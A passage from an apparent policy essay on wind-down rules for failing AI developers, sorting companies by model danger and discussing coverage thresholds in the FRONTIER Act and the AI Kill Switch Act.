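| Division or subsidiary of a rich company | parent guarantee, closure statement, minimum security staff and rules for leftover copies |
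| Company whose models are no more dangerous than free ones | ordinary bankruptcy and privacy law, plus notice to customers who can't switch quickly |

A developer that publishes all its weights falls into the last group, since no custodian could take them back. If it also holds a more dangerous unreleased model, it belongs in one of the other groups until it releases or deletes that model.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of a very large developer is a ready starting point for the first group. It covers companies that, over 36 months, took in more than $5bn and spent at least $10bn on AI. But *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that officials could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, so they couldn't extend coverage to a smaller company with an unusually dangerous model. Mowshowitz finds a related flaw in the AI Kill Switch Act, which tests a model's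 past revenue and so doesn't cover a new model at launch. A wind-down law could avoid both problems by letting the supervisor designate a company as soon as tests show that its model is dangerous.
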